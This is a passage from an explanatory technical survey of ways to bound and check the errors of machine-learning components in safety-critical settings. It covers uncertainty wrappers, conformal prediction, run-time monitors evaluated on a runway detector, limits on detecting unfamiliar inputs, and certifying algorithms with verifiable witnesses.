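At that level of confidence, a limit of 0.72% requires at least 956 error-free cases. The calibration set had about 110,000 images, but the researchers made them from just 392 series, by producing 28 artificial versions of each series and taking ten images from each version. Images of one sign tend to be easy or hard together, so they are not independent cases. If each series counts as one case, the limit could be no lower than about 1.7%, even with no errors in all 392.

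Groß and colleagues found that the limits did not understate the actual error rates on the test series. This is good evidence that the wrapper sorts images well by quality, but weaker evidence about new conditions, because the test images came from the same collection and had the same kinds of simulated defects. The researchers also left out the scope model because every test image was within the intended use.

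Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, tried the method on blood samples analysed by flow cytometry, in which cells pass a laser one at a time and the light they scatter and emit indicates their type. The researchers trained small neural networks to recognise lymphocytes, a kind of immune cell, and three subtypes. The samples came from 100 healthy donors, with roughly 65,000 measurements from each. The researchers used 33 samples for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing.

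The wrapper gave each classified cell an error limit at 99% confidence. The researchers added these limits up over a sample to get a range for each cell type's share, the figure doctors use in diagnosis. The range usually included the share experts found by sorting the cells manually, and it tended to be wider when the network was further off. In one sample, a wide range drew attention to a disagreement between the network and the manual sorting, in which the network was right and the manual sorting was less accurate. In another, the network was wrong and the range was too narrow to include the true share.

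Jöckel and colleagues suspect that the second failure arose because measurements from the same donor are not independent. The calibration set held 2.3 million measurements. If all were independent and error-free, they would support a limit of two in a million. But they came from only 33 people, and counting each person as one case gives a limit of 13% even with no errors. The right figure for a new patient lies between these extremes. The researchers consider it nearly impossible in practice to collect enough blood samples to avoid the problem.

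In the blood study, the estimates improved for every cell type when the tree could also use the network's own answer as a factor. For the X-ray model, this would mean separate leaves for scans labelled clear and scans that the model refers to a doctor. If a leaf mixes the two, its limit covers both missed disease and false alarms, and the GP cannot tell how often a clear label is wrong.

### A set of answers instead of a limit

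Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee, which applies to a set of answers rather than to a single one. In the "split" version, developers train the model on one part of their data and keep another part for calibration. As summarised in *PUNCC*, a paper about a software library of that name, the procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly a possible answer fits an input. A simple choice is 1 minus the model's own confidence in that answer.
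2. Calculate the score of the true answer for each of the $n$ calibration cases and sort the scores. If $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate, the threshold is the score at position $n(1-\alpha)(1+1/n)$, counting from the smallest and rounding up.
3. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 95%, the position is $99 \times 0.95 \times (1 + 1/99) = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. Suppose this score is 0.60. If the X-ray model assigns 0.97 confidence to "clear" and 0.03 to "needs attention", the scores are 0.03 and 0.97, and the set contains only "clear". If the confidences are 0.55 and 0.45, the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, and the set contains both answers.

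The proof depends on where the score of the new scan's true label ranks when it is added to the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 scans are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is therefore among the 95 smallest with 95% probability, and whenever it is, the set includes the true label. Ties can only raise this probability.

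The proof makes no assumption about the model, which only supplies the scores. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a post on a statistics blog, quotes a statement that the guarantee holds for any distribution of the data and any choice of score, as long as the cases are exchangeable. A poor model produces larger sets. If it can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, it will reach 95% by returning both answers for most scans.

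When a GP receives a set containing only "clear", the chance that the label is wrong can be more than 5%. The 95% is an average over all scans, including those whose sets contain both answers and so can't fail. If half of 100 scans get both answers and five sets fail, all five failures are among the 50 scans with a single answer, so the error rate for those is 10%. As with plain accuracy, the failures can also be concentrated among the sick. Developers can prevent this by calibrating separately on diseased scans, but if 3% of scans show disease, they would have to label about 3,300 scans to find 99 diseased ones.

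The 95% is also an average over the calibration sets that a hospital might have drawn, so the rate for any one hospital's set can be lower. With 99 cases, the true long-run rate of the resulting threshold lies between about 91% and 98% for nine in ten such sets. A larger calibration set narrows this range. A wrapper handles the same risk by attaching a confidence level to its limit.

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*. The wrapper gave the most reliable error estimates for single answers, but conformal prediction was not designed for that task. For sets of answers, a combination of the two methods did best. It adapted the sets better to the difficulty of the case and came closer to the target rate within groups of cases.

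Standards bodies have started to take up such methods. Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* reports that the German specification of that name, available since January 2024, lists requirements for quantifying uncertainty in machine learning and uses wrappers as an example of how to meet them. Michael Kläs, who co-developed the wrapper, was deputy chairman of the group that wrote the specification. An international specification, ISO/IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, became a registered project in August 2024.

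### When the conditions of use change

Wrappers and conformal prediction both rely on calibration data that resemble the cases the component will handle. Kläs and colleagues list three requirements for such data: the developers must not have used them to build the model, the inputs must be representative of the intended use, and the labels must be correct. They calculate the effect of a few wrong labels for a hypothetical sign reader that may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs. The developers must show this with 99.99% confidence on 100,000 stop-sign images. If all the labels are correct, the reader passes with fewer than 149 misses. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, and each wrong label may hide a miss, it passes only with fewer than 64.

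Even perfect calibration data can go out of date. Kläs and colleagues give the examples of a car that crosses into France and a new design for German stop signs. Similarly, if a hospital replaces its X-ray detector, and the detector is not one of the scope or quality factors, the wrapper will keep attaching the 0.92% limit to scans from the new one, whatever the model's error rate on them.

Wrappers handle a change in the mix of cases better than a single conformal threshold does. If winter brings more rain, more images fall into the rainy leaves and get higher limits. Each limit is still valid as long as the images in its leaf are like those used in calibration. With a single threshold, average coverage can fall. Suppose the threshold's sets contain the true answer for 98% of easy cases and 68% of hard ones. If the share of hard cases rises from 10% to 50%, average coverage falls from 95%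 to 83%.

Reweighting can correct for such a change. A method that Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019 weights each calibration case by how common its kind is in use, divided by how common it was in calibration. If hard cases go from 10% of cases in calibration to 50% in use, each gets a weight of 5, while each easy case gets about 0.56. The developers then choose the threshold so that 95% of the total weight lies at or below it, counting the new case's own weight as if its score were higher than all the others.

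Reweighting restores the 95% average on three conditions. The developers must know the weights or estimate them well. Each kind of input must have the same chance of each true answer as it had in calibration. And the calibration data must include every kind of input that occurs in use, so reweighting can't help if the new detector produces images unlike any that the hospital has calibrated on. Even then, unequal weights make the calibration data less informative. In the example, 99 cases carry about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

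Adaptive methods drop these assumptions and learn from mistakes as they occur. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a widely used version in 2021. After each case, the system adjusts the error rate that it uses to set the threshold:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate currently in use, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $e_t$ is 1 if the last set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the rate in use by 0.0095, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

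Over a long run, the share of misses approaches 5% for any sequence of cases, even if conditions change abruptly. But with these settings and a starting rate of 5%, the theory guarantees only that the share is within 9.6 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases, and within about one point after 10,000. The method can also make up for a series of misses by returning every possible answer for a while, which brings the average back toward 5% but doesn't help the patients whose sets were wrong.

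The system also needs the true answer soon after each case. A closer view may show within seconds whether a car read a sign correctly, but a GP may wait months to learn the true diagnosis, as the Leeds study of lung cancer patients found. During that time, an adaptive method would not register a missed diagnosis.

A recent proposal uses experience from the field to update a separate estimate for each situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, start with a component in "shadow mode", where it processes real inputs but its outputs do not affect the system. Engineers divide the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and count the component's successes and failures in each. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the estimated probability of success is

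$$\frac{r + aW}{r + s + W},$$

where $a$ is the success rate that the engineers assume before they have any evidence, and $W$ is the weight of that assumption. Herd and colleagues mostly set $a$ to 0.5 and $W$ to 2. They also report an uncertainty, $W/(r+s+W)$, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the system is unsure which situation it is in, the method divides the observation. For example, if rain is 80% likely, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

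Herd and colleagues applied this to a detector on a public collection of driving images. Across all conditions, it found 65.3% of 24,650 people. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22, which gives an estimate of 25% and an uncertainty hundreds of times higher than for the pooled figure. Engineers could then restrict the component's use in fog or collect more data there.

Such an estimate is not an upper limit on the error rate, and it can depend heavily on the initial assumption. The collection contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method still estimates a 33% chance of detecting such a truck, because the assumption counts for twice as much as the single observation. Developers who need a guarantee would have to calculate a cautious upper limit on the error rate from the same counts, and with so few cases that limit would be very high.

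The evidence for the method is still preliminary. Besides the driving images, Herd and colleagues tested it in a simulation with 5,000 cycles and eight situations, where it recovered the known failure rates. They have not yet reported results from a system in the field, where the method would face further difficulties. The number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions; ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations. Failures can also cluster within a situation, for instance among people in dark clothing at night.

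The method also does not discount old evidence. In clear daytime conditions, the detector found 2,758 of 4,242 people, or 65%. If a camera fault then reduced the detector's success rate to 40%, the estimate would still be 60% after another 1,000 people. The engineers also have no estimate for conditions that nobody included among the situations.

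## The view that a run-time monitor can decide which outputs to use

An error bound protects people only if the system behaves differently when the bound is high. Supporters of a third view therefore focus on deciding whether to use an output. They add a run-time monitor, a mechanism that accepts or rejects the component's inputs or outputs while the system is in use. In the clinic, the GP would see the label "clear" only on scans that the monitor accepted, and a radiologist would read the scans it rejected.

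The idea comes from ordinary safety engineering, where designers expect complex parts to fail occasionally and add simpler parts to limit the damage. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes a design in which a monitor checks a neural network that controls a machine. When the monitor detects an error, the system switches to a conventional controller that performs less well but is easier to assure. How much a monitor helps depends on the fallback available. An aircraft can continue on satellite and radio guidance when its monitor rejects a camera image of the runway, but a clinic without a radiologist has fewer options when its monitor rejects a scan.

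### What monitors look for

Researchers in different fields have built monitors for different purposes but often given them the same names. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort monitors by what they detect and build one of each kind for a camera-based runway detector.

An ODD monitor detects conditions outside the operational design domain, usually by comparing readings from other sensors with fixed limits. For the runway detector, the limits describe a cone of normal approaches. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with its wings within 10 degrees of level and its nose no more than 8 degrees down, among other limits. If any reading is out of range, the monitor rejects the image before the model processes it. For the X-ray model, an ODD monitor could check the patient's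 age and the type of machine.

Such a monitor covers only the conditions somebody measures. The domain Dario and colleagues specified also requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway with standard markings. Their image dataset came with no data on these conditions, so the monitor checks only the cone.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor detects inputs that are unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) of every training image. They then set limits that cut off the extreme values of each property, and the monitor rejects any new image that falls outside one of them. These limits inevitably cause some false alarms. If they cut off 1% of the training images at each end of each property, and the four properties were independent, the monitor would reject $1 - 0.98^4$, or about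 8%, of images exactly like those in training.

A monitor that sets limits on an image's brightness or edges can detect fog, blur or a faulty sensor. It is much less suited to detecting new content, because a picture of something the model has never encountered can have normal brightness.

An OMS monitor looks for signs that this particular model is wrong, whether or not the input resembles the training data. The abbreviation stands for "out-of-model-scope", a term from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs that it gets right,

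$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$. A perfect OMS monitor would accept every input in this set and no others, so the GP could believe every label that passed it. But to build one, the engineers would need to know the true answer for every possible input, and then they would not need the model. Real OMS monitors have to rely on symptoms of error.

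Dario and colleagues use an unusual pattern of activations as the symptom. Activations are the numbers that a neural network calculates on the way to its answer. They ran the detector on the training images and recorded the activations just before the output for every runway it found correctly. They sorted these records into groups and drew the smallest possible box around each group, bounded by the lowest and highest value of each activation. Suppose there were two activations and one group, with values from 2 to 5 for the first activation and from −1 to 3 for the second. The monitor would accept a detection with the values 4 and 0, and reject one with the values 4 and 6.

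Other OMS monitors reject low-confidence answers, or detections that appear and disappear from one video frame to the next. An uncertainty wrapper with a threshold is also an OMS monitor if it uses the model's answer as a factor.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used a public collection of synthetic landing images made with Google Earth Studio. They discarded the 36% of its 12,212 training images that lay outside the cone. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small, fast detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways, then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Each test image contains one runway and counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or reports one in the wrong place.

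To judge the monitors, they used three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In their simplest form, all three are shares of the total number of test images:

- Safety gain is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts.
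- Availability cost is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects.

The general definitions also account for consequences, so missing a pedestrian on the pavement can count for less than missing one in the road, whereas Dario and colleagues treat all errors equally.

Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The first three columns of figures below are the published results, as percentages of all images, and the last two are calculated from them.

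| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 100 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 79.5 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 80.9 | 19.9 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 89.4 | 18.1 |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 65.1 | 19.5 |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 72.3 | 17.6 |
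| OOD and OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 72.7 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 17.7 |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors. They also rejected images that the model had got right, and these made up 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reduce availability this much are not ready for safety-critical systems.

At the point of use, the pilot or the autopilot needs a figure that the paper does not give. The monitors have accepted this image, so how likely is the detection to be wrong? They accept 100 − 9.7 − 31.1 = 59.2% of images, and the model is wrong on 10.5% of all images despite the monitors. The error rate among accepted images is therefore

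$$\frac{0.105}{0.592} \approx 17.7\%.$$

The monitors accept about 1,310 of the 2,212 images, and the detector is wrong on about 232 of these. Although the monitors catch half of the errors, the risk of error is still a little more than one in six for an accepted image, compared with about one in five for all images.

Comparing the monitors with chance helps reconcile the two results. Together, the three monitors reject 40.8% of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would catch 40.8% of the errors and leave the error rate among accepted images at 20.2%. The real monitors catch 48% of the errors, which is only slightly better than chance. The OMS monitor is the most selective. The model was wrong on 38% of the images that monitor rejected, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two rejects another 13% of the images without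 lowering the error rate among those that remain. Differences of a few tenths of a point should not be taken seriously, since the test images show only 79 runways and images of the same runway are very similar.

Better monitors would presumably do better. Dario and colleagues chose simple ones to illustrate the three kinds. They also held the detector to a strict standard, requiring its box to overlap the true one by 70% rather than the more usual 50%, so some of the "errors" are runways found slightly out of place. Counting it against the ODD monitor when it rejects images that the detector got right is also a little unfair. Those images lie outside the conditions for which the engineers designed the detector, and they have good reason to ignore its answers there even if most are correct. But leaving those images out changes little. Inside the cone, the error rate is 19.6% without the other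 two monitors and 17.7% with them.

The results are quite different for damaged images. The researchers altered the test images in 15 ways, using extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. With the strongest brightening, the detector is wrong on 60.5% of images, and the OOD monitor removes all of these errors by rejecting every image. With the weakest noise, the detector is wrong on 31.9%, and the monitor removes practically all the errors by rejecting 99.8% of the images.

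*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case of a monitor so strict that it warns about every input. The monitored network is then safe, but it performs badly. Whether rejections matter depends on how often they happen. Dario and colleagues argue that damaged inputs are rare enough in practice for a high rejection rate to be acceptable, and a pilot would probably agree that a detector should be ignored when its camera is producing noise.

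In intermediate conditions, the monitor can raise the error rate among the outputs that are used. In medium fog, the OOD monitor catches 76% of the errors but rejects 79% of the images. Calculated as before, the error rate among the accepted images is 29.0%, against 26.1% with no monitor. In the strongest frosted blur, it is 43.8% against 40.7%. The monitor rejects the images with the most unusual brightness or edges, which in these conditions are not the images on which the detector fails.

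### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Much research on monitors aims to detect unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that a model is reliable on inputs like its training data and unreliable on others. Guérin and colleagues tested how far this assumption holds. They paired each of three public collections of small images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine sets showed new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images with tiny changes designed to make a network fail. Using two networks for each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

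Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect OOD monitor, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. Even this monitor caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario with new kinds of object, the easiest case. It did worse with altered images and with images designed to cause failures.

Perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs can at best return a system to its ordinary error rate. Suppose a network that is right on 93% of familiar images is given 1,000 of them, along with 1,000 pictures of objects it has no name for. It makes 70 errors on the familiar images and 1,000 on the others. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejects all the unfamiliar pictures and accepts all the familiar images, so it catches 93.5% of the errors. The error rate among the images it accepts is still 7%, the same as it would be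 without the unfamiliar pictures.

The 93.5% also depends on an unrealistic mixture. If the network were given only 10 strange pictures alongside the 1,000 familiar ones, the same perfect monitor would catch only 10 of the 80 errors. This case is more relevant to the GP, because most of the scans a clinic sends to the model will be ordinary chest X-rays, and a faint tumour behind a rib does not make a scan unfamiliar.

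An OOD monitor can also reject correct answers. In tests by Guérin and colleagues, one network classified 93.7% of ordinary images correctly and 80.4% of somewhat brightened ones. A monitor that treated all the brightened images as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for every error it caught. With stronger brightening, accuracy fell to 55.2% and then to 37.9%, but nothing in the images marks the point at which they stop being familiar. Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should stop asking whether inputs are familiar and judge every monitor by the errors it catches, which they can count using any labelled data.

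The test used affects which monitor an engineer would choose. Of six published methods, the one that draws boxes around activations caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. Judging monitors by the errors they catch also suggested leaving misclassified training images out when drawing the boxes. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and including these makes the boxes much larger. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms. Dario and colleagues drew their boxes in the same way.

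Most monitors produce a score rather than a verdict, so engineers must choose a threshold. Researchers often avoid this choice by reporting an average over all possible thresholds, which can make a monitor look good even if no one would know where to set its threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors against nine threats, such as blur or new kinds of object. They chose the thresholds using four sets of data and two criteria, which gave 1,728 results.

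The thresholds worked best when the engineers had examples of the exact threat the monitor would face. This is discouraging because monitors are supposed to protect against unexpected threats. If developers knew which threat was coming, they would normally add examples of it to the training data.

Tuning the threshold on a broad range of other threats did not help. In one case that Dang and colleagues examined closely, the eight other threats produced such widely scattered scores that the best threshold for the whole mixture suited the actual threat badly. Someone who doesn't know what threat to expect is better off tuning on ordinary images alone, with a criterion that gives equal weight to catching errors and accepting correct answers. The F1 score, a popular alternative, led to thresholds that rejected every image in 116 of 864 early experiments.

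### Whether a monitor is more reliable than the model

These results strengthen an objection to the whole approach. A monitor is itself a component, and the evidence for it is an average error rate. If the GP cannot tell from a 98% success rate whether this label is right, they also cannot tell from a 90% detection rate whether the monitor was right to accept it. Engineers could add a second monitor to check the first, but the same problem would arise.

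The objection holds if the aim is certainty about one output, but it doesn't show that monitors are useless. Suppose that 2% of the X-ray model's labels are wrong, and that a monitor rejects 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 labels, it accepts 2 wrong ones and 882 right ones. A GP who acts on an accepted label faces a risk of about 1 in 440 that it is wrong, instead of 1 in 50 without the monitor. This risk is still an average over the labels the monitor accepts, as in an uncertainty wrapper with only two leaves, but a patient would rather be in the group with the lower rate. A second monitor of the same quality would reduce the risk to about 1 in 4,000 if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

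That condition carries most of the weight, as it does when the safeguard is a radiologist. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying systems made of several parts, gives the exact rule for two parts that back each other up. If they fail with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = q_1 q_2 + \operatorname{Cov}(F_1, F_2),$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are 1 when the respective part fails and 0 otherwise, and the covariance measures how far the failures tend to coincide. If the model is wrong on 2% of scans and the monitor cannot recognise an error on 10%, a covariance of zero means that both fail on 0.2% of scans. At the highest possible covariance, 0.018, both fail on 2%, as if there were no monitor. Separate tests of the model and the monitor would give the same scores in both cases, so engineers have to test the pair together.

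Monitors that use the model's own activations are particularly likely to fail when the model does. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain that a model trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate cats from dogs. If an airplane happens to have some of those features, the model may confidently label it "cat", and a monitor that reads the model's activations or confidence has only the same features to work from. In one test, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network represented dogs much like cats. A standard monitor based on its activations scored a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Larger models and more training data did not remove the problem.

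The damaged runway images show the same weakness. On undamaged images, the OMS monitor let through 80% of the detector's errors. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor let through 94% of these errors. The detector was wrong on 89% of the images the monitor accepted but only 36% of those it rejected, so following the monitor was worse than ignoring it. This is probably because the monitor examines the activations behind each detection. If noise hides the runway completely, the detector reports nothing, so the monitor has nothing to examine. A medical monitor that checked only the abnormalities a model had found would have the same defect, because it would never check a "clear" label.

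Not every kind of damage had this effect. With the strongest brightening, the OMS monitor caught a third of the errors, a larger share than on undamaged images. Dario and colleagues recommend placing an OOD monitor in front of the OMS monitor to remove badly damaged images before the model's activations are used.

Defenders of monitoring can reply, with good reason, that a monitor need not resemble the model. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note that safety monitors are traditionally simple so that they can be highly reliable. Their example is a factory robot that must not hit anyone. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle with a laser and compares it with the robot's braking distance. Engineers can verify such a device by conventional means, and whatever causes errors with the robot's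 camera will usually not affect the laser. This stops the regress, because the monitor's reliability no longer rests on an error rate measured on sample images.

The reply is weaker when the monitor has to identify the obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues consider a car that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for another moving vehicle. A laser cannot distinguish the two, so a monitor that relied on it would have to stop the car for everything. Distinguishing them takes a camera and a learned model, which brings back the regress. Similarly, the range checks on the aircraft's position can establish very reliably that the aircraft is inside the approach cone, but the detector was wrong on 19.6% of the images taken there. In general, the monitors that come closest to checking whether the answer is right depend on the model, and engineers can trust them less than monitors that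 check something else.

Independent sensors also fail. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe tests of a self-driving golf cart that used a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, as a safety monitor for obstacles in the camera's blind spot. The lidar sometimes missed an obstacle or measured its distance badly. The testers had to move the obstacle before the lidar would trigger the brakes, and even then the cart braked much later than it should have according to the recorded data. None of these problems had appeared in computer simulation. The tests took place early in development, in a cramped laboratory with scaled-down distances, so they are weak evidence of how lidar performs on real roads. But they show that a monitor must work in the camera's blind spot as well as being independent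 of the camera.

Some engineers worry that monitors shift the burden of proving safety without reducing it. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners, mostly from the car and telecommunications industries. One complained that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor", when it should come from both together. Five had trouble defining what a monitor should measure or what its limits should be. One of them said that the computers in cars have little capacity to spare for monitoring, and that checking the model's answers against a second opinion makes the system miss more of what it should detect.

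Moving the burden can still be worthwhile if the monitor is much easier to assure than the model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists ways the argument for a monitor can fail. Engineers may be unable to fully verify a monitor that contains machine learning, and the suggested remedy is to use only algorithms they can verify. A monitor can also go out of date as sensors wear or the environment changes, so approving it once is not enough. If a person is supposed to take over when the monitor rejects an output, the argument must cover how that person does so.

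For some outputs, no suitable measurement exists at the time of the decision. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a recent programme for assuring vehicles, drones and robots, relies heavily on monitors, with a simple, verified controller as the fallback. But Zheng and colleagues accept that engineers cannot monitor every property, because some depend on hidden physical states or on the future, and others take too long to compute. They add that choosing a threshold from test data does not make it a formal guarantee. Whether a patient has a tumour is a hidden physical state in this sense. A monitor can check that the scan is sharp and the machine familiar, but it has no independent measurement of the tumour to compare with the label.

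### When unfamiliar inputs can be detected at all

Even the more modest task of recognising unfamiliar inputs has limits that better engineering cannot remove. Developers have plenty of familiar examples but, by definition, none of the unfamiliar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a method can still learn the task, meaning that its results approach the best possible as the training data grow, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

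They prove that no method can do this in every setting. One obstacle is that a familiar source and an unfamiliar one can produce the same image, and no rule that looks only at the image can then always tell them apart. For example, a new hospital's scans may be unfamiliar as a group because its patients are older or sicker, even though many of the scans look just like those from the old hospital.

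Even without the overlap, Fang and colleagues show that for a common type of neural network, the task is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but this helps little in practice because even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels come in $2^{100}$ versions, or about $10^{30}$. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere and should design different ones for different situations.

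Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result by proving that OOD detection is not learnable in general, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the learner can use any rule. Any finite set of training examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the examples do not determine which is correct. But the task becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one.

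In that case, a simple rule works: accept an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some training example, and reject it otherwise. The rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, because all of those are farther away. It wrongly rejects many familiar inputs at first, but fewer as the training data cover more of the familiar cases. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on standard tests because the unfamiliar images there are far from the familiar ones.

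Developers can work out in advance how much data the rule needs only if they also know a limit on how widely the familiar inputs are spread. Even then, the amount can be enormous. Placing examples a tenth of a unit apart takes about 10 examples along a line one unit long, 100 across a square, and 10,000 for four measurements like the image properties in the runway experiment. No collection would be large enough for the thousands of pixels in a scan, so a practical monitor has to summarise the image first. It can then miss any difference that the summary leaves out.

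The distance $\tau$ is an assumption about inputs that nobody has collected yet, so the training data cannot confirm it. A monitor should easily reject a photograph of a cat submitted as a chest X-ray, because it is far from any real scan. But if a hospital replaces its X-ray detector with a slightly different one, the new scans may lie very close to the old ones. The monitor would then accept them whether or not the model's outputs are still correct.

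## The view that some outputs can be checked or proved

A monitor checks for signs that an output may be wrong, but for some tasks the user can check the answer directly. Supporters of a fourth view want models to supply, with each answer, whatever a verifier needs to confirm it. A verifier is a procedure that is simpler than the model and that people trust independently of the model. The user then relies on the verifier.

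### An answer with its own proof

The idea comes from ordinary programming. The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both without a remainder. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and adds the equation 212 − 159 = 53. The user can confirm that 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53. The equation shows that no larger number divides both, because any number that divides 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, and no number larger than 53 divides 53.

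This proves the answer without relying on the program, so the answer would be just as certain if it came from a faulty program, a language model or a lucky guess. A wrong answer can't pass the same check. If the program returned 51, it would have to produce 51 by adding and subtracting copies of 212 and 159, but every number made that way is a multiple of 53.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys algorithms that return an answer together with a witness, which is extra information that proves the answer correct. A simple checker then accepts or rejects the answer and witness together. If the answer is a claimed greatest common divisor $g$ of two numbers $a$ and $b$, the witness is a pair of integers $x$ and $y$ such that $g = xa + yb$. In the example, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is −1. The user has to understand why a valid witness proves the answer, but not how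 the program found it.

Yes-or-no answers can have witnesses too. Suppose a host asks a program whether the guests can sit at two tables without putting enemies together. The witness for "yes" is a seating plan, and the witness for "no" is a ring of an odd number of guests in which each is an enemy of the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the two tables, which is impossible with an odd number.

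Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote the survey, took up the idea after an embarrassing bug in their software library, LEDA. One of its programs tested whether a given network could be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993, a researcher sent them a network that the program had wrongly rejected, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They took some days to find the bug. The published algorithm was correct, but the programmer had implemented it incorrectly, and users had trusted the program partly because the algorithm was known to be sound. Mehlhorn and Näher then adopted the rule that a program should justify its answers in a way the user can easily check.

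By 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms. The checkers are often short enough to be proved correct formally. In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah reports that she and her colleagues have formally verified several of LEDA's checkers.

### Models that learn to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply the idea to learned models. The model gives an answer $y$ to an input $x$, and the verifier may send it a series of queries before accepting or rejecting the answer. People write the verifier for a specific task and prove mathematically that it works. Running it must also take less computation than solving the task, since otherwise the user could solve the task directly.

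Two of the properties that Amit and colleagues define belong to the verifier. Completeness means that some ideal prover can get every correct answer accepted. Soundness limits how often a wrong answer gets through:

$$P(\text{verifier accepts } y) \leq s \quad \text{for every input } x,\ \text{every wrong answer } y \text{ and every prover.}$$

The number $s$ is the soundness error. Verifiability, the third, is a property of the model. It is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to an input drawn at random from those the model will receive in use.

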